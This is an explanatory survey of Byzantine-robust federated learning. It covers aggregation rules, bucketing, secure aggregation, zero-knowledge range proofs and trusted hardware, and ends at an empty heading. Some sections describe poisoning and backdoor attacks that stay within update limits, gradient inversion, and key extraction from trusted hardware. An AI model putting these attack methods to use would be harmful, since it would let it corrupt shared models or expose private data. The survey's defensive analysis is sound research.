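Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, pointed out that no finite G exists for some simple tasks. Suppose two honest clients fit a line through the origin with slope w and loss ½(wx − y)². One client has the data point (x, y) = (1, 0), and the other has (0, 1). Their gradients are w and 0, each a distance of |w|/2 from the average, so G² would have to be at least w²/4. This grows without limit as w grows, so a bound based on G is useless here.

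They therefore allowed the disagreement between clients to grow with the average gradient:

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖g‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how quickly the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. The line-fitting example satisfies this condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition, no method can guarantee a useful model unless

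f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

With B = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. With B = 1 it is a third, and with B = 2 a sixth. Even below the limit, the honest clients' loss may exceed its lowest possible value by at least

(G² / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The table shows the factor that multiplies G²/8μ for 100 clients.

| Bad clients | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
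|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3 | No guarantee possible |

The proof suggests why an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model in which one parameter matters only for a rare disease. Eighty hospitals have hardly any patients with the disease, so their gradients for that parameter are close to zero. Ten hospitals treat the disease, and their data favours one value. Ten dishonest hospitals send gradients that favour another. The server cannot tell which ten are honest, and the gradients from the other eighty contain almost no information about which value is right.

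Training can do better when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients are then zero at the best model, so G = 0 and the lower limit on the loss disappears. The honest updates also all shrink near the end of training, which makes an attack easier to see. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model, provided B is small enough for the proportion of bad clients. They think most realistic neural networks are large enough. But no model can fit the data of two honest hospitals that give different diagnoses for identical scans.

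### How shuffling protects a data centre

A data-centre operator can almost eliminate heterogeneity. Suppose one company owns all five datasets that produced the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. It can pool and shuffle them, then give each worker a random fifth. Every honest worker then computes an update of about 2. If a dishonest worker sends 10, the server receives roughly 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, and the median is about 2. The unusual data keeps its full influence because every worker has some of it.

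The workers' updates still differ slightly by chance, but the operator can reduce these differences by using larger batches. Larger batches do not make federated clients more alike, because each client trains only on its own data.

### Losing rare data without an attack

Robust rules can discard so much unusual data that the model suffers even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest workers, giving each worker only certain digits and making some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4 per cent. Models that scored below 90 per cent had learned only the two or three most common digits.

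An attacker can make this worse with a mimic attack, in which all the dishonest workers send the same update as one honest worker. This gives that worker's data too much influence, and the server cannot distinguish the copies from the original. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 workers, five of them dishonest, on data in which every digit was equally common.

They also proposed a remedy called bucketing, which mixes the updates before the server applies a robust rule:

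1. The server shuffles the updates.
2. It divides them into small groups, or buckets, usually of two.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with and without buckets of two.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
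| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing can bring the median closer to the average when honest clients have different data. Suppose there are ten clients, all honest, and six send 0 and four send 10. The average is 4, but the median is 0, which does not reflect the four clients that sent 10. If the server groups the clients at random into buckets of two, each bucket's average is 0, 5 or 10. The median of the five bucket averages is 5 in about 95 per cent of shuffles and 0 in the rest.

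The disadvantage is that one bad update spoils its whole bucket. If ten clients are put in buckets of two, three bad clients can spoil three of the five buckets, a majority. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that buckets of this size can lower the proportion of bad clients a rule tolerates from a half to a quarter.

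### Averaging each update with its neighbours

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not use random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. It then applies a robust rule to these averages.

With the same ten clients and f set to 1, the nine updates nearest to a 0 are all six 0s and three of the 10s, which average 3.33. The nine nearest to a 10 are all four 10s and five of the 0s, which average 4.44. The server now has six values of 3.33 and four of 4.44. Their median is 3.33, which is much closer to the true average of 4 than the original median of 0 was.

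Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods in the digit experiment from the previous section, in which four of the 17 workers were dishonest. Each figure in the table is the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across five kinds of attack.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
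| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Nearest-neighbour mixing did not improve every result. Against *A Little Is Enough*, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent.

The mathematical guarantee is less impressive than these results. If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1)

For the median with one bad client in 100, mixing lowers the guaranteed κ from 4.08 to 0.41. With ten bad clients, it raises the guaranteed κ from 5.06 to 5.39. Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee improves only when the fraction of bad clients, f/n, is less than κ/(8 + 9κ), which is below one in nine for any κ. Mixing still helped in the digit experiment, where nearly a quarter of the workers were dishonest, so the proven limit is probably stricter than necessary.

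Neither method can recover an isolated client's contribution. If four clients send 0 and one sends 10, nearest-neighbour mixing leaves the 0s unchanged and turns the 10 into 2.5, so the median is still 0. With buckets of two, only one bucket contains the 10, so the median is again 0. Both methods therefore ignore the fifth client, even if it is honest. Their remaining error is proportional to (f/n) × G². The lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved is proportional to the same quantity, so another method could improve on this error only by a constant factor.

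Centred clipping appears to avoid the problem in the bucketing table, but Wang and colleagues proved that distant updates still pull its result to one side. With a clipping limit of 1, repeated until the result stops changing, the five updates give 0.25. Their alternative ignores any update beyond a set distance and would return 0, which reduces the error if the fifth client is dishonest but increases it if the client is honest.

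### Requiring the answer to lie near the honest updates

A rule for combining updates can also guarantee where its answer will lie. Traditionally, the answer must be a weighted average of the honest updates, with no negative weights. For a model with d parameters trained by n clients, this is possible only if fewer than n/(d + 1) clients are bad. The smaller digit recogniser in the first federated experiments had 199,210 parameters, so meeting this requirement with one bad client would take more than 199,211 clients.

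*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser requirement. The answer must lie inside the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates, after the ball's radius is multiplied by c. With c = 1, this still requires too many clients when the model is large. If c can be a little larger, an honest majority is enough, and the paper's best rule needs a c of less than √2 (about 1.41).

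However, that rule has to calculate a ball for every group of n − f clients. There are six such groups for six hospitals when one is bad, and about 17 trillion for 100 clients when ten are bad. Cambus and colleagues also proved guarantees for simpler rules. The geometric median stays within c = 2.25 when ten of 100 clients are bad, and within c = 6 when 40 are bad. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that are closest together, stays within c = 1.22 with ten bad clients and c = 2.33 with 40.

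An answer can meet this requirement, and so stay close to the honest updates, even if an honest client with unusual data has no effect on it. Suppose five clients send updates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. If all five are honest, the ball runs from 0 to 10. If the fifth is dishonest, the ball is the single point 0. The best rule returns 0, which is valid in both cases, even if the fifth client is honest.

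### Which hospitals lose influence

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the drawbacks of robust aggregation rules in small groups of medical institutions. He carried out 54,214 training runs on three datasets: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions, and skin images from six centres. He tested eight aggregation rules and made each institution the attacker in turn.

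Four hospitals are too few for some defences. The usual conditions require five clients for Krum to tolerate one attacker, and seven for Bulyan. With four values, the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest and averages the other two, which gives the median. Grouping the hospitals into buckets of two would leave only two buckets, and one attacker could spoil one of them.

Malkani also measured each institution's influence when nobody attacked. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to institutions with unusual updates, which were not always the smallest institutions. In the heart data, the smallest institution, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, had the least influence, between 49 and 66 per cent of an equal share. In the skin data, the largest centre had the least influence, although it held 53.4 per cent of the training images.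 The median gave it 48 per cent of an equal share.

The model can lose accuracy when a rule discounts so much data. On the skin images, the average accuracy across categories was 49.6 per cent with plain averaging, 44.3 with the median and 23.2 with Krum. The smallest centre's own accuracy, though, rose from 76.6 per cent with plain averaging to 91.3 with the geometric median. On the heart data, the median raised overall accuracy from 70.9 to 72.8 per cent.

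Giving more weight to institutions with more data can make a robust rule less safe. A weighted median returns the value at which the clients' combined weight reaches one half. Since the largest skin centre had more than half the weight, the median was always its update. The other centres had no influence, and accuracy at one of them was 43.1 per cent, compared with 74.3 under a weighted average. If the largest centre was dishonest, it controlled the model. Malkani recommends choosing which updates to keep without regard to how much data each institution has, and only then applying weights.

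Malkani repeated each run without the attacking hospital to separate the effect of losing its data from the effect of the attack itself. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost or gained when the largest institution attacked. "Absence" is the effect of training without that institution, and "attack" is any further effect of its bad updates. The figures leave out *A Little Is Enough* because the comparison is misleading for that attack.

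| Rule | Heart: absence | Heart: attack | Skin: absence | Skin: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |

The unweighted median blocks the attack on the heart data. Accuracy still falls by almost 19 points, but the entire fall comes from losing the largest hospital's patients, and no aggregation rule can restore data that a dishonest hospital withholds.

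Overall accuracy can also hide harm to one hospital. Malkani tested a version of the *A Little Is Enough* attack that shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. On the heart data, the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the server took the median of the updates, but by only 0.3 points when it averaged them.

The study used simple linear models, and the heart dataset had only 486 training patients. Larger neural networks might fit the different institutions' data better, in which case unusual hospitals would lose less.

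### Should a server treat broken clients as Byzantine?

A robust rule's guarantee assumes that a Byzantine worker may send anything, so it also covers accidents, including faults nobody has thought of. If a software bug makes several clients send updates that are wrong in the same direction, the guarantee still holds as long as no more than f clients are bad.

Protecting against bad workers can add error even in rounds when nothing is wrong. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that an aggregation rule's worst-case error with no bad workers rises with the number of bad workers it can tolerate. They also proved that this added error can slow training.

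When a server uses a trimmed mean, preparing for more bad clients can reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data. To guard against f bad clients, the server removes the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose eight honest clients send 0 and two honest clients send 10, so the correct average is 2. With f = 1, the server removes one 0 and one 10, and the remaining eight updates average 1.25. With f = 2, it removes two 0s and both 10s, and the average falls to 0.

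Robust rules can also do worse than averaging when some clients are faulty. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that follow the training procedure but have wrong labels on some or all of their data. The wrong labels could come from an attacker or an honest mistake.

A wrong label can do only limited damage in an ordinary classifier. For each category, the gradient is the input multiplied by p − t, where p is the predicted probability and t is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p − t stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label. If the inputs also have a limited range, as pixel values do, the gradient is limited too.

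Peng and colleagues used two distances in their proof. A is the greatest distance between a mislabelled client's gradient and the honest average, and ξ (xi) is the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. Apart from constant factors, the squared gradient that remains after long training is at most

- (f/n)² × A² for plain averaging
- (f/n)² × ξ² / (1 − 2f/n)² for the trimmed mean

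The trimmed mean can do better when honest clients have similar data, because ξ is then small. If their data is very different, ξ can be about as large as A, and averaging has the better guarantee. In that case, the trimmed mean's limit is about 1.6 times that of averaging when 10 per cent of clients have mislabelled data, and 25 times when 40 per cent do.

In the most extreme experiment, each of ten clients had all the examples of one digit, and one client had wrong labels. For a parameter that helps the model recognise a 3, the client with the 3s might send an update of 1 while the others send 0. The average is 0.1, but a trimmed mean with f = 1 removes the 1 and returns 0, so the parameter does not change. The same can happen for every digit.

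Plain averaging was the most accurate method in this experiment, although the wrong labels still lowered its accuracy considerably. It was also best for neural networks trained on digits and photographs divided among clients in the same way, while the trimmed mean failed. When the clients had similar data, plain averaging was clearly the worst method for the simplest digit classifier. When their data differed moderately, two other robust methods did best on that classifier.

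The choice therefore depends on the kind of fault and on how much honest clients differ. Wrong labels and inverted pixels usually have a limited effect on an update, unlike a flipped bit. If accidents are the only concern, the server might do well to reject impossible numbers, limit the length of each update, and otherwise keep averaging. These measures would not be enough against a client that designs its errors to do harm.

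### Can poisoned data do as much damage as a forged update?

The case for plain averaging relies on bad data having a limited effect, which is not true of every model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An equivalence between data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks* (2022) that, in some federated systems, an attacker can achieve the effect of any forged gradient by choosing what data it trains on.

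For example, suppose the clients are fitting a line with the loss ½(wx − y)², which has the gradient x(wx − y). If w = 1 and the attacker has a single example with x = 1, the gradient is 1 − y. The attacker can send −19 by setting y to 20, or −1,000 by setting y to 1,001. The client calculates the gradient correctly in both cases, so the only way to stop the attack is to limit the values that y may take.

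Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each client has its own model and the system keeps these models close to a shared one. They assumed that a client with enough honest data will end up with a model that fits that data well. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a harmful model and inventing a lot of data that fits it. The system learns the attacker's model as it would any other client's, and this pulls the shared model towards it.

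This is consistent with the findings of Peng and colleagues, who assumed that the inputs were genuine, that only the labels were wrong, and that the resulting gradients were limited. The attacker in the 2022 paper can invent as many inputs and labels as it needs. A hospital that accidentally swaps two diagnoses is much closer to the case Peng and colleagues studied. They draw the same distinction between their work and a later paper by Farhadkhani and others, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024), which found certain robust rules optimal when poisoned data can do unlimited damage.

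Forged updates can still do more harm than poisoned data to a model's performance on new data. In *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved that this is possible even when the attacker makes the best possible use of both. In experiments on a simple class of models, their forged updates also did more harm than the best poisoning attack.

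For this reason, Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a client show it followed the rules without revealing its data. A client that must prove it calculated its update correctly can still invent its data, but it can't send an arbitrary vector.

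## Can a server check updates it is not allowed to see?

A server can check some properties of a hidden update, such as its size, without learning the update itself. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot apply most of the robust aggregation rules, which need the individual updates. Researchers have found several ways around this, but most slow training or give up some privacy.

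### What an update reveals

In simple models, anyone who sees an update can calculate the data behind it. Suppose a model computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from two pixels, and the loss is (s − t)², where t is the correct answer. The gradient has three entries:

2(s − t)x₁, 2(s − t)x₂ and 2(s − t)

Dividing the first two by the third gives x₁ and x₂, the client's pixels. For example, if the pixels are 0.9 and 0.2, t is 1 and all the parameters are zero, the client sends −1.8, −0.4 and −2. Dividing −1.8 and −0.4 by −2 gives 0.9 and 0.2. If the client averages the gradient over several pictures, the divisions give only a blend of the pictures.

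With deep networks, the attacker usually has to search for the client's picture instead. The attacker starts with a random picture, computes its gradient, and adjusts the picture until the gradient matches the client's. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister, Dröge and Moeller used this method to reconstruct recognisable photographs, even from the gradients of fully trained networks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that later attacks have targeted large batches and the text used to train language models.

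The risk that a server could reconstruct training images from updates now looks smaller than early demonstrations suggested. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined modern image classifiers and object detectors, and concluded that reconstruction is improbable in well-optimised systems, even from the gradient of a single image. That conclusion assumes the server follows the procedure and only studies what it receives. A dishonest server can send out an altered model that makes updates leak more, and Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues point to several such attacks in *RoFL* (2021). Hiding the updates is therefore still a sensible precaution.

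### Adding numbers without revealing them

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol that most later work builds on. Suppose clients A, B and C hold updates of 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

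| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 +2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 +6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2 −6 | −4 |

The server adds 12, 4 and −4 to get 12, which is also the sum of 3, 5 and 4. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

In practice, the masks come from a large fixed range and the arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock. If the range were 0 to 99, C would send 96 instead of −4, and the total of 112 would wrap around to 12. Every possible message is equally likely, whatever the update, so a single message reveals nothing about the update.

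The mask for a real update needs a number for every parameter, so exchanging masks would take too much communication. Each pair of clients instead agrees on a short secret number, called a seed, and both clients expand it into the same mask. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties derive a shared secret from public messages. The server relays those messages but cannot work out the secret from them.

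### When a client drops out

Suppose C loses its connection before sending its message. The server has 12 and 4, which add up to 16, but A's and B's updates add up to 8. The other 8 comes from the masks that A and B share with C, which C's message would have cancelled.

In case it drops out, each client first splits its secret key among the others using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose C's key is 9. C picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line 9 + 4x. It gives A the line's height at x = 1, which is 13, and B the height at x = 2, which is 17. A single point could lie on a line with any starting height, so neither client can work out the key alone. Two points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. If C drops out, A and B send their points to the server, which recovers the key, recomputes the masks 2 and 6, and subtracts them from 16. Larger groups use curves that take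 more points to determine.

But if C was only slow, its message of −4 may arrive after the server has recovered the masks. The server can then add 8 and read C's update. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that mask's seed among the others too. If C's private mask is 10, C sends 6, and removing the shared masks leaves 14, so C's value of 4 is still hidden. For each client, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. Clients can also sign the list of clients still present, so a dishonest server cannot show different lists to different clients. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds similar checks for recordings of brain activity and requires the server to commit in advance to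 the clients' public keys.

The server has much more computing to do when clients drop out. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds of computing per client. The server took 4.9 seconds when every client finished and 181 seconds when 10 per cent dropped out, because it had to recompute the masks between each missing client and all the rest. Later protocols reduce the work by having each client exchange masks with only a few dozen others.

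### One bad number in a hidden sum

Now suppose C enters −100 instead of 4. It sends −108, and the server computes

12 + 4 − 108 = −92

If updates normally lie between 0 and 10, something is clearly wrong. But A or B could have caused the same total, and none of the three messages looks suspicious alone. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest repeating the round with other clients when the result is obviously bad. They admit that this would probably miss a client that only doubled its real update. An attacker whom the server often selects could also force it to keep repeating rounds.

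Most robust rules fail here because the masks cancel only in a sum. A has the smallest update of the original three but the largest message, so sorting the messages to find a median or trimmed mean is meaningless. Krum would fail too, since A's and B's updates are 2 apart but their messages are 8 apart. The server can compute only a plain sum, which a single dishonest client can set to any value.

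### Proving that a hidden update is small

One solution is for each client to prove that its update lies within set limits. Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL system does this with zero-knowledge proofs.

The client begins by sending a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server cannot see the number inside, and the client cannot change it later. For a number w, the commitment is

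gʷ × hʳ

where g and h are public and r is a random number that hides w. The calculation takes place in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards to w. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. The server can therefore add up hidden numbers.

Suppose every number in an update must lie between −8 and 7. Adding 8 shifts this range to 0 to 15, which four binary digits can express. For each number, the client commits to the four digits, then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they encode the shifted number. A value of 3 becomes 11, or 1011 in binary. A value of −100 becomes −92, which four binary digits cannot express, so the client cannot produce a valid proof. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which combines the proofs for all the parameters into one short proof.

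RoFL can also limit the length of the whole update, using commitments to the squares of its numbers. It still has to limit each number separately, because the arithmetic wraps around. For example, if the arithmetic only covered 0 to 99, a 10 in the update would have a square of 100, which would count as 0.

The proofs add a lot of computation and communication. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client took 154 seconds on a fast machine, and 477 on a slower one, to prove that every parameter was within the limit. The server spent about 19 seconds checking each client's proof, and each client uploaded 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection.

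The server can save time by checking a random selection of parameters, which it chooses only after the client has committed to all of them. If a bad update breaks the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of its parameters, checking about 3,700 of them is enough, because the chance of missing every violation is

0.995³⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000001

This cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. But an attacker who breaks the limit in only one parameter would escape detection about 98.6 per cent of the time.

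A dishonest client could also spoil the sum by using inconsistent masks, even if its update is within the limits. RoFL detects this but cannot repair the sum, so the server has to abandon the round. An attacker who does this repeatedly could stall training.

### Removing cheats without starting again

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) avoids these restarts by having clients check one another. Each client splits its update into secret shares and gives one to every other client, along with a share of a proof that the update passes a public test. The other clients check their shares and report to the server, which combines the reports and leaves out any update that fails.

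Some of the checkers may also be dishonest. If m clients are dishonest, reconstructing a secret must require at least m + 1 shares, or those clients could pool their shares and read it. Correcting up to m false shares requires another 2m, for a total of 3m + 1. EIFFeL therefore works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are dishonest.

The public test can be any formula that checks each update separately. For example, the server could publish a reference update, computed from trusted data, and require every client's update to point in roughly the same direction. The median and Krum would not work because they compare clients' updates with one another.

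With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train a small digit classifier. If the proportion of malicious clients stays the same, doubling the number of clients quadruples each client's work.

ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) combines proofs like RoFL's with a more efficient form of secure aggregation (*OLYMPIA*, 2023). One version stops when it detects a cheat. Another identifies and removes cheats, but this takes many exchanges of messages between the server and the clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) calculates that this version would usually finish within 9 to 13 exchanges for groups of 500 to 2,000 clients.

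The number of exchanges matters because phones can drop out during each one. A protocol that fails when more than 10 per cent of clients are missing can tolerate losing 3.3 per cent in each of three exchanges, but only 0.9 per cent in each of eleven. With more exchanges, the server therefore has to wait longer for slow phones in each one.

Armadillo needs three exchanges. Each client encrypts its update with a short key, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of about 500 clients holds shares of the keys and gives the server only the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Each client also proves that its update is within the limits and correctly encrypted. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN.

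These figures are for very small models. The largest updates in the tests had about 16,000 numbers, less than a tenth the size of the smaller digit recogniser in the first federated experiments. For these largest updates, a client needed 15 seconds of computing on a recent Apple processor and uploaded 660 kilobytes.

Adding checks can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Armadillo is provably private only if the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could forward false information to a committee member, whose complaint would then reveal an honest client's key. Ma and colleagues also question the designers' claim that RoFL and ACORN protect privacy against a dishonest server, because nobody has proved it for the versions that check updates.

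Similar proofs can let outsiders check the server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server has to prove that it followed its published aggregation rule. The paper also suggests a type of anonymous signature that would stop one client from submitting several updates in the same round.

### A geometric median from repeated sums

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui showed in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) that a server can approximate the geometric median using secure sums alone. The server sends the clients a guess y, and each client gives its update x a weight of 1/‖x − y‖, which is small if the update is far from the guess. Secure aggregation then adds up the weighted updates and the weights, and the server computes a better guess:

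new y = sum of (weight × x) / sum of weights

Suppose the three updates are 3, 5 and −100, and the first guess is their average, −30.7. The distances from this guess are 33.7, 35.7 and 69.3, so the bad update gets about half as much weight as each of the others, and the next guess is −16.8. The next four are −7.6, −2.2, 0.7 and 2.2, approaching the geometric median of 3.

Each guess requires another secure sum, so six guesses take roughly six times as much communication as one. The extra sums also give the server more information. If five hospitals took part in five such sums, the server would receive about as many numbers as their updates contain, which might be enough to work out the updates.

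The main weakness is that clients calculate their own weights. In the first step, C should contribute −100/69.3, or −1.44, but nothing stops it from sending −1,000. Because each step is a plain sum, a client that lies can control the result. The method therefore suits clients whose data or training has gone wrong but whose software still follows the aggregation procedure.

### Secure sums over small groups

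The server can also divide the clients into random groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a server that follows the protocol learns nothing beyond those averages. The method is the same as bucketing, except that the server can't see the updates inside each bucket.

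Larger groups give more privacy but less protection from dishonest clients, because one bad update can spoil a whole group. The table shows how many of 1,000 phones can be bad if most groups must contain no bad clients, even when each bad client lands in a different group.

| Clients per group | Groups | Bad clients allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499 |
| 10 | 100 | 49 |
| 50 | 20 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 |
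| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Very small groups also give little privacy. If one hospital in a pair colludes with the server, they can subtract that hospital's update from the pair's sum to reveal the other's. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server and clients do not collude. Regrouping the clients every round can also leak information, because the server may be able to compare sums from different rounds and infer what individual clients contributed.

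FedGT, which Xhemrishi and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses overlapping groups to identify bad clients. Suppose nine hospitals are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server receives a secure sum for each row and each column. It can test each sum, for instance by measuring the resulting model's accuracy on its own data. If only the second row and the third column fail, the hospital where they cross is probably the bad one. If two hospitals in different rows and columns are bad, the server is left with four suspects.

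The six sums do not reveal any single hospital's update. If two hospitals at opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid each sent 1 more, and the two at the other corners each sent 1 less, every sum would stay the same. In experiments with small groups of organisations, FedGT often produced better models than Pillutla and colleagues' geometric median.

### Two servers, or one sealed machine

Checks take much less computation if two independent organisations each run a server. A client can split an update of 4 into random shares, such as 9 and −5, and send one to each server. Neither share reveals anything alone, and each server can add up the shares it holds. In *PRECAD* (2021), the servers also jointly calculate each update's length from the shares, and they learn only whether it is within the limit.

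The same approach can handle rules that compare clients. In *SLVR* (2025), several computing parties find the median length of the hidden updates and reject any that are much longer. They also test each update on data from a few other clients, without revealing the update or the data. Since some of those clients may lie, the protocol drops the extreme scores and averages the rest.

This approach depends on the organisations not sharing what they hold. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that companies had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with a non-profit as the second party.

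Trusted execution environments, which Google and Meta have built into their federated systems, require only one server. A program inside the protected hardware could decrypt the updates, then run Krum, take a median or test every update on trusted data, and release only the new model. In a system like Meta's, which adds up gradients from phones, the program could reject an oversized gradient before adding it to the total.

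Clients then have to trust the hardware, even though the server's operator has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to monitor traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to prove which program is running. An operator with such a key could impersonate a protected machine and read whatever clients sent to it. The researchers also extracted signing keys from software running inside the protected environment on AMD machines.

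### Is the conflict one of principle or of cost?

A server can check that hidden updates stay within simple limits. The main difficulty is the computing resources this takes, which have fallen. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one proof that a client's input was in the correct range would take more resources than their entire protocol. Four years later, a RoFL client could prove limits on a 262,000-parameter update in 9 seconds, using random checking. This kind of proof is still far from practical for large language models.

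More complicated rules are also possible in theory. Ma and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that a powerful server and many weak clients can compute any function of hidden inputs, with little work for each client. The proof relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data. It is unclear whether the method is practical.

Some of the conflict would remain even if cryptography added no overhead, because the result of a robust rule can itself reveal an update. Krum returns one client's entire update. The median of 3, 5 and −100 is 3, which is the value A sent. Multi-Krum averages several selected updates, which reveals less about each one.

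Hiding updates also makes it harder to find out why one failed a test. The server may detect that a hospital's update was too long, but an engineer cannot examine it to see whether the cause was a software bug, an attack or unusual patients.

### How an update within the limits can do harm

A limit stops a client from sending −100, but the client can still send the most harmful update allowed. If updates must lie between −8 and 7, C can send −8 instead of 4, which lowers the sum from 12 to 0. Attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* are designed to stay within the range of honest updates, so they can pass any size test that honest clients pass.

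Lycklama and colleagues tested how well limits on the length of updates prevent backdoors. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median length, since clients can report the lengths of their updates without revealing the updates. This limit stopped a single attacker from planting a backdoor in one round. Even when the attacker took part in every round, backdoors that affected common inputs, such as one that made the model read ordinary 7s as 1s, worked less than 10 per cent of the time.

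Backdoors for rare inputs were harder to stop. With one attacker among 30 clients in each round, the attack made the model read 7s written in a European style as 1s half the time after 75 rounds. In a second experiment, one attacker among 40 clients needed 500 rounds to make the model classify a certain airline's planes as trucks half the time.

The reason is that few honest clients have such examples, so few of their updates correct the error. Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare input, and the attacker sends the maximum allowed value, 0.6, every round. If the other 29 clients send 0, averaging moves the parameter by 0.02 per round, or 1.5 after 75 rounds. If those clients had relevant examples, each would need to send only about −0.02 to cancel the attack.

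An attacker can make a common input rare by adding an unusual pattern of pixels. In an experiment, doing this to ordinary 7s raised the backdoor's success rate by more than 85 percentage points. A stricter limit could slow the attack, but it would also slow honest learning. A model that cannot learn from rare examples would be less useful to the people who have them.

For phones, a limit on the length of each update is still useful, because an attacker would have to control many of them to take part in nearly every round. A hospital takes part in every round, so a dishonest one could stay within the limit and slowly teach the model to misdiagnose a rare disease that no other participant treats.

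## Does differential privacy make training more robust or less?

Differential privacy can make training more robust or less, depending mainly on who adds the noise. When a trusted server clips every update and adds noise to the total, it also limits what a dishonest client can do. If each client instead adds noise to its own update before sending it, the honest updates become more scattered, which makes a false one harder to spot.

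### The definition

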